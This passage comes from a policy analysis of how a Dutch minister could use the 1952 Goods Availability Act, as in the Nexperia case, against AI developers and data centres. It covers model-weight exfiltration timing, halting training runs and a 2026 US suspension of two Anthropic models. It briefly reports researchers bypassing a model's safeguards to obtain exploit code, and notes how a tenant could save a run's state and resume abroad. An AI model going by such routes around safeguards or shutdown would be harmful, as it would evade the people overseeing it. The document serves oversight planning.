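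In the Rosneft case, the ministry took over the votes within two days and still won in court, an exception to the expected trade-off between fast, deep control and legal safety. It could do this because parliament had written a suitable power a few months earlier. The judges could check the order against a text that mentioned trusteeships, energy companies and threats to supply. A Dutch judge reviewing the Nexperia order would have to decide whether a 1952 law about goods covers a ban on dismissing staff.

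Britain gained such a power by passing a law in one day, but this approach would have been dangerous in the Nexperia case. A bill becomes public when a minister presents it, and usually some hours or days earlier. Zhang could have used that time to sign over a patent, a risk that did not apply to Jingye's blast furnaces because they could not be moved so quickly. A government trying to stop assets from leaving the country needs an existing power or a court willing to act without warning the other side.

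A forced sale removes an unwanted owner permanently, which the Dutch order could not do, but it can be slow. Nexperia still owned Newport well over a year after Britain ordered it to sell. If the Dutch ministry had used a similar power in September 2025, it would still have needed another way to stop the alleged transfers while Wingtech looked for a buyer.

For the situation Karremans faced, the German trusteeship seems the best model. One order would have suspended Wingtech's votes and let a trustee replace Zhang, so the Minister would not have depended on directors bringing a case. When Beijing restricted exports, he could also have offered to return the votes, which he could not do while a court controlled them. Still, leaving control to a court had an advantage, because the Enterprise Chamber heard Zhang's side within a week and gave reasons for its decisions, whereas Rosneft waited six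 months for its judgment. A government-appointed trustee would also have made it harder to convince Beijing that this was not a takeover.

No German or British power would have kept control of the factory in Dongguan, because a trustee would have had no more authority there than the directors in Nijmegen had.

### Dutch and European reforms since October 2025

The Goods Availability Act already lets a minister act against a company that has had the same owner for years, as the Nexperia order showed. In the Tweede Kamer debate of December 2025, Grinwis, an MP for the small Christian party ChristenUnie, asked whether this law and the Vifo Act were enough to protect Dutch interests. He recalled that the ministry had seen no vital security interests at stake when NXP sold the business to Chinese investors in 2017. The evaluation that Karremans promised does not commit the government to amending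 the Act. An amendment could usefully specify whether the Act covers knowledge and staff, and what kind of emergency can justify an order.

The planned extension of the Vifo Act to AI and other technologies would bring more deals under review, but it would not let a minister intervene because an existing owner behaves badly. If Wingtech bought a Dutch AI company, the ministry could examine that purchase, but not Wingtech's conduct at Nexperia.

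The revised EU rules on screening foreign investment have the same limit. The European Commission proposed them in January 2024, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. Every member state must screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including semiconductors and AI, whereas the 2019 regulation let member states choose whether to screen at all. The reform also covers purchases that a non-EU owner makes through a subsidiary in the EU, as Wingtech might through Nexperia. National governments still make the final decision. The Commission's proposal would have given them at least fifteen months after a deal's completion to review it if nobody had notified them. That might cover a recent purchase, but not one as old as Wingtech's.

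Dassen, the Volt MP, wanted a broader measure and asked in the same debate about a "51 per cent rule" for strategic sectors, which he compared with Chinese practice. Such a rule would presumably keep majority ownership in European hands. Applying it to existing companies would amount to a forced sale, with the delays and compensation disputes that such sales bring.

The EU's 2024 Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026 and covers companies already in business. If the member states declare an emergency, the Commission can ask companies for information about their stocks and production, and ask them to prioritize certain orders. But it cannot suspend a director or stop a company from moving its patents. The Act also excludes semiconductors, because the EU's 2023 Chips Act has its own crisis rules for them.

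Under those rules, the Commission can require some chip factories to fill priority orders, mainly factories that received a special EU status or public support on condition that they accept such orders. The member states did not activate the rules during the 2025 shortage. Doing so would have helped little anyway, because the missing step was packaging in China, where the Commission cannot give orders.

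None of these EU measures would have given Karremans a better tool on 30 September 2025. The newest European powers over existing owners are national and narrow in scope. Germany's law of February 2026 applies only to companies subject to a particular EU ban on dealings with Russian state-owned firms, and Britain's laws of 2025 and 2026 apply only to steelmakers.

### Legal and political precedents

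A legal precedent is a court ruling that binds or guides later judges. In England, lower courts have to follow higher ones. Dutch and German judges usually follow their highest courts too, though they mostly have no formal duty to. A political precedent is an action that shows other governments what they can do and what the consequences may be. A minister can cite it as an example in cabinet, but it does not bind judges.

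The Rosneft judgment is a legal precedent in Germany. It would not bind a Dutch court, but the court could draw on its reasoning, particularly on acting without a hearing and on why temporary control is not expropriation. However, the German judges were applying a law written for trusteeships. The Gazprom order has only political weight, because no court tested the nationalisation. It was still influential, and the ministry used the same method on Rosneft five months later.

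The Nexperia order is a political precedent that the next minister can cite, but no court has ruled on it, so the minister cannot assume that judges would uphold a similar order. The Enterprise Chamber's ex parte ruling carries legal weight for directors at other Dutch companies unless the Supreme Court overturns it, but it concerns company law and gives ministers no new powers.

Companies, like governments, learn from such cases. Baker McKenzie advises companies in strategic sectors to work out in advance how a similar intervention would affect them. A company might then find a second packaging plant, which would make supply safer for everyone. A foreign owner could also register future patents outside the Netherlands, where a Dutch order would be much harder to enforce.

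## Applying the procedure to an AI company

The Goods Availability Act would give a Dutch minister strong control over an AI company's buildings and chips but weak control over its models. No known author has applied the Nexperia order to an AI developer. *The Netherlands Targets Chip Governance*, from the technology research firm Forrester, comes closest, presenting the case as a precedent for intervening when a company's intellectual property is at risk. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign investment screening could have saved chipmaker Nexperia* advises officials to ask who makes a company's strategic decisions and whether its key functions could move elsewhere. An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be moved much faster than a chip factory.

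The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure as the far end of a range of measures. Short of seizure, a government can decide who keeps a model, who may release it and who may use it. An order under the 1952 Act falls somewhere in the middle, because it restricts what a company does with its property but leaves the owner in place.

The three cases below are invented. The answers are inferences from the text of the Act, and no court has confirmed them. The answers also assume that the Minister can show the required link to war or a related emergency, which was already hard to show for car chips.

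| | Dutch developer whose foreign owner is moving the weights | Dangerous training run in a rented Dutch data centre | US developer with only a Dutch sales office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the good? | Weights, training code, chips | Chips, building, power supply | Office equipment; the weights are in the US |
| Who holds it? | The Dutch company and any cloud firm storing the weights | The data centre operator and the foreign tenant | The US company |
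| Which limb of Article 2 fits? | (a), no change of location or use | (b), change how the chips are used; (a) before the run starts | (a) or (b) on paper |
| Who must comply? | The company and the cloud firm, but not the owner | The operator and the tenant | The US company, if a Dutch order can bind it at all |
| What can officials inspect? | Offices, servers, transfer logs | Server halls, contracts, power and network records | The sales office's papers |
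| What happens on refusal? | Officials cut the connection and prosecutors can bring charges, but copies abroad stay there | Officials can switch off the machines themselves | Very little |

### Copying the weights of a Dutch developer

The case most like Nexperia would be a foreign-owned AI developer in Eindhoven whose managers have started sending its best model to the parent group's servers in its home country.

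The Goods Availability Act's 1952 definition of goods includes intangible things, so model weights probably count. But copying them leaves the original in place, which Dutch judges have long found awkward in criminal cases. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a person could not embezzle computer data by copying them, because the owner still had them. In 2012 it held that a virtual amulet and mask in the online game RuneScape could be stolen, because the victim had lost them. Neither ruling is about the Act, but both suggest how a judge might reason about it.

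The same difficulty affects the choice of limb. Copying a file does not change its condition, and the original stays where it is. It is easier to call the copying a change in how the company uses the file, which limb (a) covers, because the company now supplies the model to someone else.

The Act's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because the Netherlands still has the weights after the copying, so they are as available as before. The Minister would need evidence that the owner also planned to delete the Dutch copy, or to move so many chips and researchers abroad that nobody in the country could run the model. Karremans said he had reports of a similar plan at Nexperia. If the Minister feared only that a foreign army might get a copy, export controls would be more suitable. Since 2023, the Dutch government has applied a national export control to some of the machines that make advanced chips.

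If the company stores its weights with a cloud firm, the Minister can deliver an order to that firm too, because the Act covers anyone who holds the goods. This would be useful if the developer's managers sided with the owner, since the cloud firm could block the transfer without their cooperation. The company could challenge the order, but Baker McKenzie notes that judicial review does not suspend it.

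To detect a transfer of model weights, inspectors could demand the transfer logs and look for an unusually large flow of outgoing data. They would be less likely to find weights carried out on a disk. The Dutch government announced in October 2025 that the Minister could block or reverse harmful decisions at Nexperia. For model weights, only the power to block would be of much use, because inspectors who found a breach could cut the connection but not retrieve the copy.

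### Thirteen minutes

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in a little over 13 minutes.

The ministry took twelve days from the first reports about Nexperia to the order. In that time, the same connection could send the model abroad about 1,300 times. The Enterprise Chamber responded within a day, which would still be enough time for 108 copies. A poor home connection, about a thousand times slower, would need only nine days to send one copy.

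Moving chip production takes months, so Nexperia still had much to protect when the ministry heard about the first transfers. Model weights can be copied much faster, so a minister can act in time only if someone tells him about the plan beforehand or the company has technical limits that slow the transfer.

An order could still protect later versions of the model. Developers replace their models often, so a stolen copy loses much of its value within about a year. The owner would then want the next version. The order could also keep the chips in the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips, power and buildings are the obvious candidates because they can't be sent over the internet.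 But keeping Dutch chips in place would not hinder an owner that already had enough chips in its own country.

### When the directors and the owner agree

The Enterprise Chamber could act at Nexperia because three executives turned against their chief executive. The Eindhoven developer might have no such executives. If its directors and its owner all want to move the weights, the company will not petition the court.

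A trade union could bring a case, but most AI start-ups probably have few union members. That leaves the advocate-general, who would have to give the judges valid reasons to doubt that the company was run properly. A subsidiary that gives its parent a model at a fair price, and can still pay its staff and creditors, is not obviously mismanaged, because the harm would fall on the country rather than the company. Zhang's wafer orders were different because Nexperia paid for wafers it did not need and he stood to gain.

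The court could therefore help if the owner was taking the developer's assets without paying for them. It would be less useful against a well-run company whose interests differed from the State's.

Dutch law also lets a company give an outsider the right to start an inquiry procedure, either in its articles or by contract. The State could ask an AI developer for this right in return for a subsidy or time on a public supercomputer. The State would then no longer depend on a director or the prosecutor to bring a case, though the judges would still apply the same test.

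### A training run in a rented data centre

In the second case, a foreign company has rented thousands of chips in a Dutch data centre and is training a model on them remotely. The Minister receives credible reports that the model will be able to break into power companies' control systems.

An order would be easier to carry out here than at Nexperia. The Act counts users of goods as holders, so it covers both the tenant and the operator. The operator has a building, staff and other customers in the Netherlands, which gives it good reason to obey. If it refused, officials could go in and switch off the machines themselves, and in an urgent case they could do so without a written warning.

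Establishing what the tenant was doing would be harder. Power records can show that thousands of chips have been working at full load for weeks, but not what they are being used to train. The contract may list only "computing services", and the tenant may have encrypted its data. Inspectors with the legal right to enter a server hall might also not know what to look for. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a state can keep its formal authority and still lack the technical capacity to check AI systems.

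Stopping the run would also not destroy the model. Developers regularly save the state of a run so that they can resume it after a fault. With a common training method, the saved state of a model with 500 billion weights takes up about seven terabytes, which the tenant could send out over the same connection in about an hour and a half. It could then continue the run elsewhere once it had found enough chips. Officials should therefore cut the outside connections before they stop the chips.

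A training run may also be spread over several countries. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a project that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Switching off the Dutch part of such a run might only slow it down. The largest runs still depend on many chips close together, so for now switching off a single building can have a large effect on them.

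### Keeping goods available by switching them off

The main legal difficulty with using the Act in an AI emergency is that it exists to keep goods available, while a minister who halts a training run wants to prevent something from becoming available.

The Minister's best argument starts from the ban in limb (a) on changing how a good is used. The chips are goods. Last month universities, hospitals and ordinary companies used them, and now the tenant wants them for a single three-month run. Nobody else could use the chips during the run, so they would be unavailable in the ordinary sense. The Minister can forbid the new use to keep the chips free for an emergency, and the run cannot go ahead without them.

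A ban on changes of use under limb (a) works best before the training run begins. Once the run is under way, training is the existing use, and a ban would protect it. The Minister would then have to use limb (b), which lets him order a holder to change how a good is used. He could tell the operator to return the chips to their former customers or keep them in reserve. Limb (a) might still be useful at the end of the run, because offering the finished model to customers would be another change of use.

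Dutch administrative law forbids the government to use a power for a purpose other than the one parliament gave it for, so a judge would ask why the Minister really gave the order. If the judge went through the ministry's files, as German judges did in the Rosneft case, and found a long discussion of a dangerous model but nothing about a shortage of chips, the judge would probably overturn the order.

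A more candid argument would let the Minister state his motive openly. Article 2, as printed in the Staatsblad, allows a minister to keep "goods" available by giving an order about "a good", and does not say that the two must be the same. The Minister could therefore stop the chips in order to keep power stations and hospital equipment available.

The drawback of this reading is that it would let a minister give orders about any object that might damage another, whereas the drafters of 1952 were thinking of owners who moved, altered or used up the goods the country needed. The Minister would also have to predict what an unfinished model could do. A judge might accept a fairly low probability of very serious harm, as the German court did for fuel supplies. But the Act still requires a link to war. The Minister could probably show that link if a foreign army was behind the training run, but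 could hardly do so if a commercial developer was being careless.

Limb (c) offers a narrower route, letting a minister forbid people to consume a good without permission. Electricity may well count as a good. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a dentist who had tampered with his meter, on the grounds that electricity was a good he could steal. In a real power shortage, a minister could plausibly order a data centre to use less electricity. Without a shortage, such an order would be another pretext.

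Even if training consists only of changes to the weights, a ban on changing them would not necessarily prevent training, because the tenant could train a copy and leave the protected file unchanged.

An order might stop a run in practice even if it was unlawful, because the operator would probably obey and a challenge would not suspend the order unless a judge granted interim relief. By the time of a judgment, the State might have gained several months, but it could also owe the tenant a lot of money. A minister should not plan to use the Act this way, and parliament could remove the temptation by enacting a proper power to halt runs.

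### A US developer with a sales office

In the third case, the Minister could control little more than a sales office's desks, laptops and customer contracts. The model weights are in American data centres, and the people who train and release the models work in the United States.

The Act allows orders that a holder must carry out abroad, so the Minister could send the American company an order about its weights. But he could hardly enforce it in the US, and prosecutors could not charge a sales manager in Amsterdam who had no part in the decision to disobey.

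The European Commission has a more suitable power under the EU's AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. That would protect European users from a dangerous model but would not stop its training or its use elsewhere.

The Goods Availability Act would be better suited to the opposite emergency, such as the US government ordering a developer to cut off Dutch hospitals. Cloud companies often run American models for European customers on servers in Europe, so the Minister could order a Dutch data centre to keep the model in place and in use. Such an order would plainly fall under limb (a), because it would keep a good available. It might still fail, since the developer could probably disable the model remotely by withdrawing the keys that decrypt the weights. The cloud company would also have to disobey either the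 Dutch or the US government.

### The American withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems against attacks.

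The US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter telling the company to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

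The controls were prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several less capable models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations, about a hundred according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

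*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The precise legal basis is unclear. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces it to a category of controlled technology that the US created in January 2025. *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, says the measure did not clearly fall into any existing category. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the government lifted the controls, its letter said a licence was "no longer required".

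The directive worked faster than the Nexperia order partly because export controls are meant to restrict access, so the department did not have to present a withdrawal as a way of keeping something available. The developer was also in the department's own country. But the department still relied on Anthropic, because the company's engineers were the ones who knew how to switch the models off. They did so within hours, with no inspector present.

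The directive could have slowed development even though it was not aimed at training, because many of Anthropic's researchers are foreign. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the company kept its owners and managers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) compares keeping the controls to telling Anthropic to stop developing future models. It also describes as plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it. If so, American officials did something similar to a Dutch minister halting a training run by banning a change of use.

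Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the United States now licenses AI models without a law establishing such a system. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and on 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of users at the government's request. The rules behind this remain secret, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the rules cover or whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

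One of the administration's sharpest critics accepts that a government may have to act against a dangerous model. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Anthropic, the company targeted by the intervention, wants much the same thing. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

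### What a foreign state could withhold

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament that the cabinet had no warning of the June directive. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO lost access to Mythos 5, The Next Web reports, and when the British government asked for an exception, it was told there was "zero chance". None of this was retaliation, but Washington could use the same tool to retaliate if a Dutch minister halted an American company's training run.

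**Model access** would be lost first, within hours, because nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's servers. Carmakers, by contrast, had a few weeks' stock of Nexperia's chips. The harm would depend on what substitutes were available. AI Frontiers expected the June cut-off to do limited damage in the short term, because users could switch to other American models or to open ones that anyone can download. A wider ban could remove the other American models too, but downloaded models, the closest equivalent to a stockpile, would keep working.

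**Cloud services** would be harder to replace. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure. Dutch politicians have worried most about DigiD, residents' login for tax, benefits and other government services. Its systems run at Solvinity, a Dutch firm that the American company Kyndryl wanted to buy. Taylor Wessing's *The potential acquisition of Solvinity by a US entity* (2026) explains that American sanctions could prevent Kyndryl from operating freely in the Netherlands. The Dutch government reviewed the takeover under the Telecommunications Act, which lets it examine who controls important digital infrastructure. The Act would not help much against a dangerous tenant in a data centre, because it deals with a company's owner.

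Restrictions on **chips** would take the longest to have an effect. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists advanced processors, manufacturing equipment and design tools among the things governments can restrict. Chips already in Dutch data centres would keep working for years, but new ones would stop arriving, and developers would gradually fall behind.

The Netherlands has one strong source of leverage of its own in ASML, the Veldhoven company that is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. But withholding new machines would take months or years to hurt American chip companies, while Dutch users could lose access to their AI models the same day. ASML also needs American parts. Threatening to withhold machines might help to prevent retaliation, but it would do little to end it quickly.

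If the owner were Chinese, China's government could not easily take back open models that Dutch companies had already downloaded, but it could stop exports of other goods, as it did with Nexperia's chips. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the June directive as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, which is reason enough to plan for them from any country.

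### Preparing for an AI emergency

jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at an AI lab, assumes that a determined government can always change the law and asks what would happen after it decided to act. In an AI emergency, the Dutch ministry might have minutes to work that out, so officials would have to do most of the work in advance:

1. Draw up a confidential register of the main AI developers and data centres. For each one, record who owns it, where it keeps the weights and backups, who can log in from abroad and who can shut the machines down. Karremans has already agreed to list the country's critical entities, so the ministry could add them there.

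2. Get written legal advice on whether weights and their copies are goods, and on whether limb (b) covers a shutdown. If the second answer is no, ask parliament for a temporary halting power with a clear trigger, a short term and quick review by a court. This has to happen before an emergency, because a public bill would warn the company.

3. Find people who can recognise a dangerous training run. MPs noted in questions published by the Dutch House of Representatives (2026) that the Netherlands, unlike Britain and the US, has no AI safety institute to test models itself. Until it does, the ministry could arrange to borrow experts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies call on outside specialists vetted in advance, and a ministry could do the same.

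4. Prepare draft orders with technical instructions. In a data centre, officials should cut the outside connections, save the state of the run and the logs, and only then stop the chips. Each operator should also name someone who answers the phone at night and has the authority to act.

5. Make agreements with developers while relations are still good. The State could ask for advance notice of large transfers, approval by two people, a spare copy of the weights in the Netherlands and the right to start an inquiry procedure. It could also ask for a limit on outgoing data from the servers that store the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to leave, which would give even a slow ministry time to act. The talks with Nexperia dragged on for almost two years, so these agreements need deadlines and a consequence for missing them.

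6. Check what the government and essential services would lose if a foreign state retaliated. This includes software that uses a foreign model without its users knowing. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for both direct and indirect connections of this kind. Hospitals and ministries should test a replacement before they need one, and keep a downloaded model in reserve.

7. Choose in advance which officials in allied capitals to call, and write down what would end the order. Anthropic got its models back after it had built a new filter and government researchers had tested it. A Dutch order could name a similar condition from the start, such as an independent test of the model.

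8. Rehearse all of this against the clock, with the first report arriving late on a Friday, as the American letter did. The ministry should measure how long it takes to reach the data centre's night contact, get a signature and cut the connection. If the total comes to more than 13 minutes, the limit on outgoing data matters more than anything else on this list.
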